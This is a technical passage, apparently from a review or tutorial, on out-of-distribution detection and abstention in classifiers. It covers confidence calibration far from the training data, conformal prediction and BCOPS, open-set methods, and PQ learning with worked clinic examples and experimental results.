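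Unlike the bound for Bayesian networks, this one gives a definite distance and level of confidence, but it depends on a sensible measure of distance. Measuring distance in standard deviations may work for a blood reading and a temperature reading, but sliding a photograph a few pixels sideways can change most of its pixel values without changing its content. If γ is large, the network is unsure about ordinary new photographs, and if γ is small, its confidence extends well past the data. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

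A Gaussian process classifier behaves in much the same way. It treats the log-odds as an unknown function that is zero on average before training and takes similar values at nearby inputs. This similarity is usually assumed to fade with distance, so training examples change the estimate only nearby. Far from them, the estimate returns to zero and the probability to 50%. This caution can make the stated probabilities less accurate closer to the training data. On the satellite images, for example, a Gaussian-process probe was better calibrated under thick cloud but worse on clean images.

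Exact Gaussian processes also require too much computation for most large datasets. One compromise is to apply an approximate Gaussian process to a neural network's internal features, but an input far from the training data may still have features close to the training data's. Kristiadi and colleagues tried this with a CIFAR-100 network. The combined model's average confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 was 43%, far below an ordinary network's 99.5% but far above the 1% that would indicate no preference among the 100 classes. Its AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-100 images was 0.631, worse than the ordinary network's 0.788.

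### Doubt that outgrows the scores

A classifier can become unsure far from its data even while its scores keep growing, as long as the standard deviation of those scores grows faster. In Bayesian logistic regression, the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds grow at the same rate, so confidence levels off. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, adds a random function to each class score of a trained network, with a mean of zero and a variance that grows with the cube of distance. At a large distance t, the moderated log-odds shrink like t/√(t³) = 1/√t, so with K classes every probability tends to 1/K. The researchers proved this for any number of classes under MacKay-style approximations.

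The added variance is tiny near the data, so this construction hardly affects inputs that are only slightly unusual. The researchers therefore also applied it to the network's internal layers, where an image with ordinary pixel values can still lie far from the training images. They measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the confidence threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With the extension, the average FPR@95 over five test sets fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for a digit network, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for a CIFAR-10 network. Tuning the extension on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar data.

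PreLoad, the method in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gives the network one extra class for unfamiliar inputs and needs no distribution over weights. The known classes' scores are weighted sums of the network's last internal features, and the extra class's score is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with only positive weights. Suppose there is one feature, g, and a known class scores g while the extra class scores 0.01g² − 10. At g = 10 the scores are 10 and −9, so the known class wins. The extra class overtakes it at about g = 109, and at g = 200 it leads 390 to 200.

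The paper proves that for a ReLU network, under a mild condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually gets the highest score along almost every ray, but the proof doesn't establish how far out this happens. The paper also notes that some networks never become arbitrarily confident. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, keeps all later scores bounded, although bounded scores can still produce a confidence of 99.99%.

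The researchers trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives FPR@95 on random noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six sets of images with valid pixel values; two of those sets were noise.

| Method | Scaled noise, CIFAR-10 network | Valid images, CIFAR-10 network | Valid images, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
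| Bell curves fitted to the internal features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Extra class without squares | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Adding the squares lets the extra class detect scaled noise consistently, whereas without them it did so in only some training runs. On valid images, the squares make no clear difference, and nearly all the improvement comes from training on the assorted images. The bell curves in the second row also detect all the scaled noise, but they miss over a third of the valid unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and two thirds for CIFAR-100.

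### Training on noise to be unsure

Since valid images lie inside a box, it may be enough to make a network unsure within that box. Hein and colleagues proposed to do this by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log P(y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\log\max_k P(y=k\mid u)\Bigr]$$

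The first term is the usual penalty for giving a correct label a low probability. The second term averages over noise images u and is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. To make the noise, the researchers shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. Half the images in each training step were noise.

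A network that is unsure on every noise image used in training can still be confident on other images very close to them. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore changes each pixel value of a noise image by at most 0.3, searching for the version with the highest confidence, and applies the penalty to that version. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

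| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Both methods reach the ideal 10% on noise without making the network less accurate on CIFAR-10. They also help on house numbers, which neither network saw in training, but not on CIFAR-100 photographs or classrooms. Those images show objects and scenes that the network has no label for, but they are photographs like its training images and look little like blurred noise.

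The result also depends on the training data. When a network was trained on house numbers, ACET reduced the share of CIFAR-10 photographs it accepted as familiar from 34.8% to 14.0%, again with 95% of familiar images accepted. So house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs are easier to tell apart than two collections of photographs, whichever of the two the network was trained on.

Neither method guarantees low confidence outside the noise it trains on. The networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem about rays still applies. In the paper's noise-scaling test, ACET raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. When the scaled images were clipped to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence on 3.4% of them, and the house-number network did so on 50.2%.

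### Far away and new are different things

If a patient has the third disease but readings typical of disease 2, no method that uses only the marker level and temperature could lower its confidence for this patient without also lowering it for ordinary patients with disease 2. The clinic would need another measurement that differs between the two diseases.

A model that returns 50% far from its training data can also discard a correct prediction, for example when a patient with disease 2 has an unusually high fever but the marker works as usual at that temperature.

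Flattened probabilities also don't show why a classifier is unsure. A doctor who sees only a 50% from a Gaussian process cannot tell whether the patient is midway between the two diseases or resembles neither. The first patient may need a more precise test, and the second a search for another diagnosis. PreLoad's extra class distinguishes the two cases.

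## How can a classifier return an empty set of labels, with a guarantee?

Prediction sets can distinguish ambiguous patients from unfamiliar ones, but building the clinic's earlier sets required knowing the bell curve that each disease follows. Conformal prediction, the subject of a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, instead uses held-out examples of each class and a score for how typical an input is, so it works without knowledge of any distribution's shape.

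### Ranking one patient among a hundred

Suppose the clinic keeps back the records of 99 patients with disease 2. It scores each one by closeness to the average for disease 2, so a higher score means a more typical patient. When a new patient arrives, the clinic computes their score in the same way and finds its rank among all 100 scores, counting from the lowest. The rank divided by 100 is the patient's p-value for disease 2. With n held-out patients, the formula is

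$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ \text{score}(x_i)\le \text{score}(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The clinic keeps label 2 if the p-value is above α. At α = 5%, it drops the label when the new patient ranks among the lowest five.

For a patient with a marker level of 13 and a temperature of 37 °C, about 60 of the 99 held-out patients would have lower scores, so the classifier keeps the label. The patient with the same marker level and a temperature of 41 °C would almost certainly rank last, which gives a p-value of 1%. Comparing this patient with 99 held-out patients who have disease 1 would also give 1%, so the classifier removes both labels and returns an empty set.

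The guarantee comes from exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. If the new patient has disease 2 and comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest five is exactly 5%. Ties can lower this chance but not raise it. The argument doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and it works for any scoring rule that the clinic fixes before looking at the held-out records.

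Even random scores would achieve the guaranteed coverage, because it comes from ranking the scores. They would keep label 2 for 95% of patients with disease 2, but also for 95% of everyone else. The choice of score determines how many wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs the method excludes.

Papers differ slightly on the cut-off. Guan and Tibshirani also keep labels at the fifth-lowest rank, which raises coverage to 96% with 99 held-out scores. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a study of multiple sclerosis, does the same by keeping every label with a p-value of at least 0.05.

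The number of held-out records matters too. With n records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a clinic with fewer than 19 could never drop a label at α = 5%. The 95% coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out records. With 99 records, a particular clinic's coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points around 95%, which falls to about 0.2 points with 9,999 records.

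Because the clinic tests each disease against its own held-out patients, coverage is 95% for each disease. If a method guarantees only average coverage, its coverage can fall below the guaranteed level under label shift. Suppose 90% of patients in the records have disease 1, and a method covers all of them but only half of those with disease 2. Its average coverage is 95%, but it would fall to 75% if the two diseases became equally common.

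### The smallest sets with the required coverage

Many scores give valid sets, so the designer needs a reason to prefer one. Guan and Tibshirani start from an assumption about the test distribution:

$$Q(x)=\sum_{k}\tilde\pi_k f_k(x)+\varepsilon\,G(x)$$

The known classes may occur in new proportions π̃_k in the test data, but each class keeps the same density f_k as in training. Outliers make up a share ε of the test data and have an unknown density G.

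They then look for the smallest prediction sets C(x) that still cover each known class:

$$\min\int |C(x)|\,\mu(x)\,dx\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k\bigl(k\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here |C(x)| is the number of labels in the set, P_k is the probability for members of class k, and μ(x) is a weight that determines how much an extra label costs at x. The problem splits into one problem per class. Including label k for inputs near x adds coverage in proportion to f_k(x) and costs μ(x). The cheapest way to reach 95% coverage is to start with the inputs where f_k(x)/μ(x) is highest and stop once the region contains 95% of the class. So label k belongs in the set when

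$$\frac{f_k(x)}{\mu(x)}\ge q_k$$

where a share α of class k has a ratio below q_k. In the journal version of the paper, Guan and Tibshirani prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Three choices of μ give three methods. If μ is constant, the ratio is the density of the class, which gives the density-level set, the rule behind the ellipses in Guan and Tibshirani's opening picture. If μ is the training density P(x), the ratio equals the posterior probability divided by the class's share of the training data. This in-sample ratio set has the same weakness as confidence, because the factor of 80 trillion that should reveal the feverish patient cancels again. Guan and Tibshirani choose the test density, μ(x) = Q(x), and call their method BCOPS, for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets. They prove that this choice minimises the average number of wrong labels per test input.

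The earlier example with one measurement shows how the three differ. Class 1 has a mean of 0, class 2 has a mean of 3, and outliers with a standard deviation of 20 make up one test input in a thousand. With the true densities and α = 5%, the regions are as follows.

| Method | Weight μ | Label 1 | Label 2 | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-level set | constant | −1.96 to 1.96 | 1.04 to 4.96 | below −1.96, above 4.96 |
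| In-sample ratio set | training density | below 1.64 | above 1.36 | never |
| BCOPS | test density | −4.40 to 1.64 | 1.36 to 7.41 | below −4.40, above 7.41 |

Every method may leave out the true label for 5% of each class. The density-level set splits these misses equally between the two sides of the class, so half of them are ordinary inputs on the outer edge that get an empty set. BCOPS puts almost all its misses where the two classes meet, so it returns both labels less often, but most of its misses are wrong labels rather than abstentions.

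In this example, the density-level set abstains on 86% of the outliers and BCOPS abstains on 77%. The test data contain so few outliers that excluding more of them would improve BCOPS little. If a third of the test data were outliers, its upper limit would fall from 7.41 to about 5.7.

An empty set can also mean that an input is ambiguous between known classes. At α = 10%, BCOPS would give label 1 to inputs up to 1.28 and label 2 to inputs from 1.72. Inputs in between would get an empty set, even though they lie where the two classes overlap most. Guan and Tibshirani acknowledge this and note that a small α makes it less of a problem.

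### Learning the ratio from unlabelled inputs

With real data, BCOPS does not estimate f_k and Q separately. It trains a classifier to tell members of class k from unlabelled test inputs. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier gives x the probability

$$v_k(x)=\frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x)+Q(x)}$$

of coming from class k. This probability rises and falls with f_k(x)/Q(x), so both rank inputs in the same order, and conformal prediction needs only the order. The full procedure has four steps:

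1. Split the labelled training data and the unlabelled test data at random into halves A and B.
2. For each class, train one classifier on half A to tell that class's training inputs from the test inputs. Train another on half B.
3. Score each test input in half A with the classifiers from half B, and rank it among the training inputs of each class in half A. Keep the labels for which its rank is high enough.
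4. Do the same for the test inputs in half B, using the classifiers from half A.

The split preserves exchangeability. If a test input in half A belongs to class k, the classifier that scores it and the class k training inputs in half A was fitted without any of them. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any classifier and any sample size, provided that class k has the same distribution in the training and test data.

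A poor classifier makes the sets larger and lets more outliers through, but does not reduce coverage. Guan and Tibshirani used random forests, which average many decision trees, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They advise against a classifier that outputs only labels, because it provides almost no ranking. They also describe a version that retrains the classifier for every test input instead of splitting the data. It uses the data more efficiently, but they rejected it because it takes far more computation.

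### One useful measurement among ten

Guan and Tibshirani compared the three methods on simulated inputs with ten measurements each. The first measurement separated the two classes, with a mean of 0 in class 1 and 3 in class 2, and the other nine were noise. They generated 1,000 training inputs and 1,500 test inputs, and a third of the test inputs were outliers. The outliers resembled class 1 except that their second measurement had a mean of 3 instead of 0. All three methods used conformal ranking at α = 5%, and the two ratio methods used random forests.

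| Method | Outliers given an empty set | Known inputs given only the right label | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-level set | 46% | 57% | 96% | 97% |
| In-sample ratio set | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The coverage is about right in every row, so it does not help to choose between the methods.

The density-level set does badly because the noise hides the useful measurement. The most typical 95% of class 1 lies within a squared distance of 18.3 from the class's centre. Members of class 2 have an average squared distance of about 18 from that centre, and roughly half of this comes from the nine noisy measurements. So about half of class 2 also gets label 1, even if the densities are known exactly. The outliers' average squared distance is 19, so about half of them also fall inside the region for class 1.

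The in-sample ratio set handles the known classes well because its forest learns to use the first measurement. But the second measurement does not help separate class 1 from class 2, so the forest does not learn to use it, and most outliers are labeled as class 1. The second measurement is useful to BCOPS because high values are common in the test data and rare in class 1.

This test favours BCOPS because outliers made up a third of the test data and differed from class 1 in a single measurement. The forest therefore had about 250 examples in each half from which to learn one simple rule.

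### New digits and new attacks

In the next experiment, Guan and Tibshirani trained on 10,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 5 from MNIST and tested on 10,000 images of all ten digits. They varied α from 1% to 99% and plotted how often each method gave wrong labels. Every label is wrong for the digits 6 to 9, so only an empty set is correct.

On these new digits, BCOPS did best, the in-sample ratio set came next, and the density-level set did worst. On the familiar digits, BCOPS did slightly worse than the in-sample ratio set with the same type of classifier, so it gave up some accuracy to detect more outliers. The density-level set was again far behind. The in-sample ratio set did much better on new digits than its poor results in the simulation would suggest. Guan and Tibshirani explain that the features that separate the known digits from each other also help distinguish new ones.

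Their largest experiment used records of computer network connections from a 1999 contest (KDD'99). The training data contained normal connections and two types of attack (smurf and neptune). The test data contained the same three types of connection and a mixture of other attacks. A random forest trained in the usual way correctly classified 99.999% of the connections of known types, but it classified more than half of the new attacks as normal.

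BCOPS used random forests too, with α = 0.05%, the value at which its estimated abstention rate on outliers reached 95%. The 2019 version of the paper gives these counts, with smurf and neptune combined:

| True type | Set says normal | Set says attack | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48,635 | 0 | 29 |
| Known attacks | 0 | 193,858 | 113 |
| New attacks | 171 | 1 | 8,581 |

BCOPS gave the right label to 99.94% of the connections of known types and abstained on nearly all the new attacks. In both versions of the paper, the text gives an abstention rate of 97.3% and a test set of about 180,000 connections, but the table's counts imply a rate of 98.0% and add up to 251,388 connections. The published percentages for the known types match the counts, and neither discrepancy changes the conclusion.

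With BCOPS, a network operator would mistake fewer new attacks for normal connections. About 9% of the connections that the ordinary forest labeled normal were new attacks, compared with 0.35% of those that BCOPS labeled normal. But BCOPS also returned empty sets for 142 of the more than 240,000 connections of known types.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about real networks. The researchers randomly divided examples of the known types between the training and test sets, so these types looked the same in both. On a real network, normal traffic would also change over time. Divekar, Parekh and colleagues (2018), who compared alternatives to the KDD'99 data, note that several studies question whether KDD'99 is suitable for developing modern detectors, partly because it contains no modern attacks and its classes are very uneven in size.

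### Estimating the abstention rate on outliers

The operator of a real network can't count missed attacks, because nobody has labelled them. Guan and Tibshirani estimate the share of outliers that get an empty set, which they call γ, by subtraction. If N test inputs produce N_∅ empty sets, and members of class k get an empty set at a rate γ_k, then

$$\gamma\approx\frac{N_\varnothing-\sum_k N\tilde\pi_k\gamma_k}{N\left(1-\sum_k\tilde\pi_k\right)}$$

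The numerator is the number of empty sets that the known classes do not account for, and the denominator is the number of outliers. Held-out training data provide γ_k, but the shares π̃_k are difficult to estimate.

For this, the method finds one region for each class where that class is common and outliers, by assumption, never occur. By default, the region contains about 80% of the class. Since only known classes can appear there, the share of test inputs in each region is a sum over the known classes, which gives one equation per class:

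$$Q(S_l)=\sum_k \tilde\pi_k\,P_k(S_l)$$

Training data provide the probabilities P_k(S_l), and unlabelled test data provide Q(S_l). This extends Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift to data with outliers.

Suppose the clinic's region for each disease contains 80% of patients with that disease and 1% of those with the other. Among 10,000 new patients, 40.4% fall in the first region and 32.5% in the second. The equations then give 50% for disease 1 and 40% for disease 2, which leaves 10% as outliers. If BCOPS returns 1,250 empty sets, and 5% of the 9,000 patients with known diseases get one, those patients account for 450. The remaining 800 must come from the 1,000 outliers, so γ is 80%. The other 200 outliers make up 2.3% of the 8,750 patients who received at least one label, a share Guan and Tibshirani call the false labelling rate.

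The clinic can repeat this for different values of α and choose one that acceptably balances missed diagnoses and missed outliers. In the simulation and on the digits, the estimates of both rates were fairly close to the true values.

When the assumption about the regions is wrong, the method tends to look better than it is. In the example, if 10% of the outliers fall in the region for disease 1, the equations count them as patients with disease 1, so the estimated share of outliers drops from 10% to 8.8% and the estimated γ rises from 80% to 91%. If all the outliers were indistinguishable from patients with disease 1, the estimated share would be zero.

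### What can go wrong

The coverage guarantee applies only to the known classes, so a method that gives every patient the set {1, 2} has 100% coverage but never detects an outlier. Guan and Tibshirani prove that the average number of labels per test input approaches the minimum as the data grow, but only if the classifiers learn the true density ratios. Even a method that reaches this minimum can miss outliers that resemble a known class.

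BCOPS also needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs that contains enough outliers to learn from. If one patient in a million has the third disease, a batch of 10,000 patients has a 1% chance of containing such a case. If the batch contains none, the classifiers are trained without any temperature of 41 °C. Logistic regressions would then put almost no weight on temperature and give the clinic's feverish patient, at 41 °C, nearly the same score as a patient at 37 °C. BCOPS would probably return {2} for the feverish patient, whereas the density-level set would be empty.

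Guan and Tibshirani suggest two changes to the weight μ for such cases. With a small batch, μ could be a mixture of the training and test densities. For a single new input, μ(x) could be the larger of the training density and a constant c. Ordinary patients would then get in-sample ratio sets. For the feverish patient, the tiny density under each disease would no longer cancel, because the denominator could not fall below c. They report no tests of either idea.

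The guarantee also depends on every known class looking the same as in training. If the clinic bought a new thermometer that read 1 °C too high, which is two standard deviations, the classifiers in BCOPS would learn that high temperatures distinguish the test data from the records. With perfect classifiers and no outliers, about 63% of ordinary patients would get an empty set, compared with about 42% for the density-level set. BCOPS reacts more strongly because its classifiers use any difference between the test data and each class, whether it comes from a new disease or a faulty thermometer.

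If many of the sets were empty, the clinic would at least know that something had changed. But sending most patients to a doctor would be excessive if the only problem were a faulty thermometer. Guan and Tibshirani propose extending the method to allow for simple changes of scale and position in the measurements, and warn that without such restrictions it is impossible to determine from the data what has changed.

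### Testing for outliers without a batch

A hospital that only wants to know whether a patient belongs to the population in its records can compute a single p-value by pooling held-out patients across all diagnoses. Bates, Candès and colleagues developed such tests in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (2023). The tests don't require diagnoses or a batch of unlabelled test inputs, but the score must still distinguish outliers from ordinary patients.

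When outliers are rare, most patients with a low p-value can still be ordinary. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 10 of them have a third disease, and all 10 get a p-value of at most 5%. About 50 of the other 990 will too, so only about one in six of the flagged patients has the third disease. A cut-off of 0.1% would leave about one false alarm, but it requires at least 999 held-out records and might miss some of the 10. False alarms also tend to occur together, because all the p-values use the same held-out records. If those records contain unusually few atypical patients, every ordinary new patient is more likely to trigger an alarm.

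### A label for classes not yet seen

In some applications, new classes appear routinely. A face recognition system, for example, regularly receives images of people who are not in its gallery. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats all the data as exchangeable draws from one population with a possibly unlimited number of labels. In this setting, a new label is one that the sample does not yet contain, so it does not make the input an outlier.

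Ordinary conformal prediction loses coverage when new labels appear, because its sets contain only known labels. If a share ν of inputs have new labels, coverage can't exceed 1 − ν. In an example from Xie and colleagues, half of new inputs have an unseen label after 100 observations, so coverage is at most 50% even though the user asked for 90%.

To fix this, they add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen label. If the true label is new, a prediction set that contains the joker counts as correct. For each input, the method first tests whether the label could be new, and adds the joker to the set unless the test rules this out. The method divides the permitted miss rate α between this test and the usual choice among known labels.

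Exchangeability also makes it possible to test for labels that nobody has seen. Among n + 1 exchangeable observations, the last is as likely as any other to be the only one with its label. The share of observations whose label occurs exactly once in the data is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next label is new. This is the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate the chance of finding a new species. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show a person who appears in no other photograph, the next photograph has about a 5% chance of showing someone new. Xie and colleagues combine such counts with the features of the input, so that the joker does not have to appear in every set.

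This reasoning would not help the clinic. Its records contain two diseases with many patients each and none that occurs only once, so the estimated chance of a new disease is zero. If the third disease started to spread after the clinic collected its records, the new patients would also not be exchangeable with the old ones. For this reason, Xie and colleagues distinguish their problem from outlier detection, and they suggest that future methods could combine the joker with abstention on true outliers.

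### Checking an old model with a few new labels

If a developer can label some inputs from the new population, conformal prediction can use them as the held-out data. The ranking argument then applies to the new population, however much it differs from the training data. But the resulting coverage is an average, so it can hide failures. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. Its sets could reach 90% coverage by being right for everyone in the first group and wrong for everyone in the second.

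Their method trains an audit model on part of the new labelled sample to predict whether the old model is right about a given input. With two classes, this gives a new probability for each label. If the old model predicts class 1 and the audit model gives it a 40% chance of being right, class 1 gets 40% and class 2 gets 60%. Conformal prediction on the rest of the labelled sample turns these probabilities into label sets with the required average coverage. A second version of the method aims for the same coverage both among inputs that the audit model classifies as reliable and among those it classifies as unreliable.

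Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of microscope images from several hospitals. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. The researchers used between 200 and 2,000 labelled images from this mixture and aimed for 90% coverage. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% on average but fell clearly short on images where the old model was often wrong. Retraining the model on the new labels gave unnecessarily large sets for both easy and hard images. The audited versions improved coverage on the hard images and kept the sets about as small as those from standard conformal prediction. Results were similar for CIFAR-10 photographs when the researchers severely altered the contrast of 10% of them.

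When a prediction is doubtful, the audit method adds labels to the set, whereas BCOPS removes them. For a blurred image of a known kind of tissue, {tumour, no tumour} is a reasonable answer, because one of the two labels is right. For a patient with the clinic's third disease, {1, 2} would wrongly suggest that the patient has one of the two known diseases. The audit model might learn that the old model fails on feverish patients, but only if the labelled sample included some of them. Even then, the clinic would need a third label to record their disease.

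## What can be proved when the test data may come from anywhere?

BCOPS guarantees coverage only if each known class looks the same in use as in training, so a faulty thermometer can invalidate the guarantee. Learning theorists have proved other guarantees that allow the test inputs to come from any distribution Q, however unlike the training distribution P. These guarantees assume that a single rule f gives the correct label for every input from either distribution. The learner isn't told f, only a family F of rules that includes it, such as all the ways of dividing a plane into two classes with a straight line. It receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q.

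This is an extreme form of covariate shift, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that never occur under P. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that classifies lung scans as normal or abnormal. Software trained on scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. This is covariate shift because the definition of an abnormal scan stays the same even though the scans change.

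### Why the learner must be able to abstain

If the clinic sends everyone with a temperature above 39 °C to a hospital, its records can't show whether a high marker level in those patients means disease 2 or disease 1. If F contains a rule for each possibility and every test patient is above 39 °C, a learner that always answers has an error rate of at least 50% under at least one of the two rules, however many records it has.

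A learner that always abstains makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also limit abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues limit them on new inputs from the training distribution P, because the test inputs may all be unfamiliar and no fixed limit could be guaranteed for them.

The learner also needs the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose each rule in F labels points 1 inside some interval of a line and 0 outside it, and all 1,000 training examples are labelled 0. The true interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and beyond these examples. If the learner answers 0 in every gap, an adversary who knows f can make every answer wrong by choosing test inputs only from the true interval. If the learner abstains in every gap, it abstains on nearly every new input from P.

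Given 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can abstain in gaps that contain more than 30 of them and answer 0 elsewhere. At most 32 gaps can contain that many. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 30 errors.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turned these requirements into a definition, which they named PQ learning after the two distributions. For every P, every Q and every f in F, the learner must, with high probability, achieve

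$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{abstain on }x]\;+\;\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\text{answer }x\text{ wrongly}]\;\le\;\tau$$

where τ is a small number that the user chooses. The abstention rate on Q can be higher than the rate on P, but by no more than the total variation distance

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int |P(x)-Q(x)|\,dx$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

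1. Train a classifier h from F that gets every training label right.
2. Search F for a rule that matches h on every training example but differs from it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the two differ on more than a share τ of the test inputs, abstain wherever they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The true rule f also fits the training labels, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, h therefore differs from f on at most a share τ of the test inputs that it still answers. Each round removes more than a share τ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/τ rounds. The algorithm never abstains on a training example, so it will rarely abstain on new inputs from P if F is not too flexible.

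An ordinary training program can carry out the search in step 2. The developer gives it an artificial dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with its usual label and each remaining test input once with the opposite of h's label. The rule in F with the fewest errors on this dataset is the one the algorithm needs. This assumes that the program finds the best rule, which can be very hard.

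The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of F. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in F can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals on a line and 3 for straight lines in a plane. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, Rejectron provably limits abstentions on P to about 10% and errors on Q to about 20%, with 95% probability. Real results may be much better, but halving these limits takes roughly four times as much data.

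Apart from a logarithmic factor, the limits are proportional to √(d/n), so they shrink more slowly as n grows than the usual limit for P = Q, which is proportional to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no PQ learner can avoid the square root for every family. Suppose that one kind of input makes up 1% of P and all of Q. Among 100,000 training examples, about 1,000 are of this kind. If d = 10 and the learner classifies these inputs, its error on Q is roughly 10/1,000, or 1%. If it abstains on them instead, it abstains on 1% of P. Either the error on Q or the abstention rate on P is therefore about 1%, which equals √(10/100,000).

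### Repeated mistakes in handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of their approach on handwritten letters. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test, half the images were capitals of the same letters, and a capital counted as the same class as its lower-case form. In the other test, half were copies of eight images that the classifier had got wrong, one for each letter, with a single pixel slightly changed in each copy.

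The simplified version trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstained on images that were clearly from the test set. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors in either test and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 76.8% in the test with copied mistakes.

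The copies were hard for SelectiveNet because each one looked like an ordinary letter. Only the large number of near-identical images in the test set was suspicious, and SelectiveNet did not use the test set to decide when to abstain. The experiment supports using unlabelled test inputs but does not test the theorem, which requires the full algorithm and the best rule in F.

### Min-max abstention

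Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replaced the two separate rates with Chow's cost model, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier h from F that gets every training label right.
2. Consider the set V of all rules in F that also get every training label right. The true rule f is in V.
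3. For any choice of abstentions on the test inputs, find the rule in V that would make the total cost highest if it were the true one.
4. Choose the abstentions that make this highest cost as low as possible.

The method can abstain on test input x_i with any probability a_i between 0 and 1, so the last two steps amount to solving

$$\min_{a}\;\max_{g\in V}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[a_i\,c+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1\{g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)\}\Bigr]$$

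where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if g and h give different labels and 0 if they give the same one. The formula contains nothing that the learner doesn't know. Since f is in V, the actual average cost can't exceed the value that the method minimises.

Kalai and Kanade bound this value by imagining a helper who knows which test inputs are unfamiliar. One can create a test set from Q by drawing n inputs from P and replacing a share of them, on average TV(P,Q). The helper abstains on the replaced inputs, at a cost of c for each. The others are ordinary inputs from P, on which two rules that both fit the training data rarely differ. The min-max choice does at least as well in the worst case as the helper's choice, apart from a small allowance for approximate computation. The expected average cost is therefore at most

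$$c\cdot TV(P,Q)+\frac{2d\,\lg(3n)}{n}$$

where lg is the logarithm to base 2.

With c = 0.1, TV = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the two terms are 0.01 and about 0.0036, so the expected loss is at most about 0.014. Always abstaining would give a loss of 0.1, and never abstaining could give slightly more than 0.1 if the classifier were wrong on all the unfamiliar inputs.

With fewer than about 2,900 training examples, the bound here exceeds 0.1, so it no longer shows any advantage over always abstaining. The method is safer than the bound suggests, because always abstaining is one of the choices the method considers.

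A simpler method would abstain whenever two rules in V give an input different labels, but it could reject everything even when P and Q are the same. In the interval example, every new input gets label 1 from some rule in V, since an interval can fit in any gap. If the test inputs are spread over many gaps, however, no single rule in V gives label 1 to more than a few of them. Min-max abstention can then answer 0 almost everywhere with little risk. If hundreds of test inputs fall in one gap, it abstains on them.

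The min-max bound avoids the square root in PQ learning because it has no separate limit on abstentions under P. Kalai and Kanade also show that their method can produce a PQ learner with an expected guarantee similar to Rejectron's. A developer can handle a new input by swapping it for one of the test inputs and solving the problem again.

### Inputs on which every rule agrees

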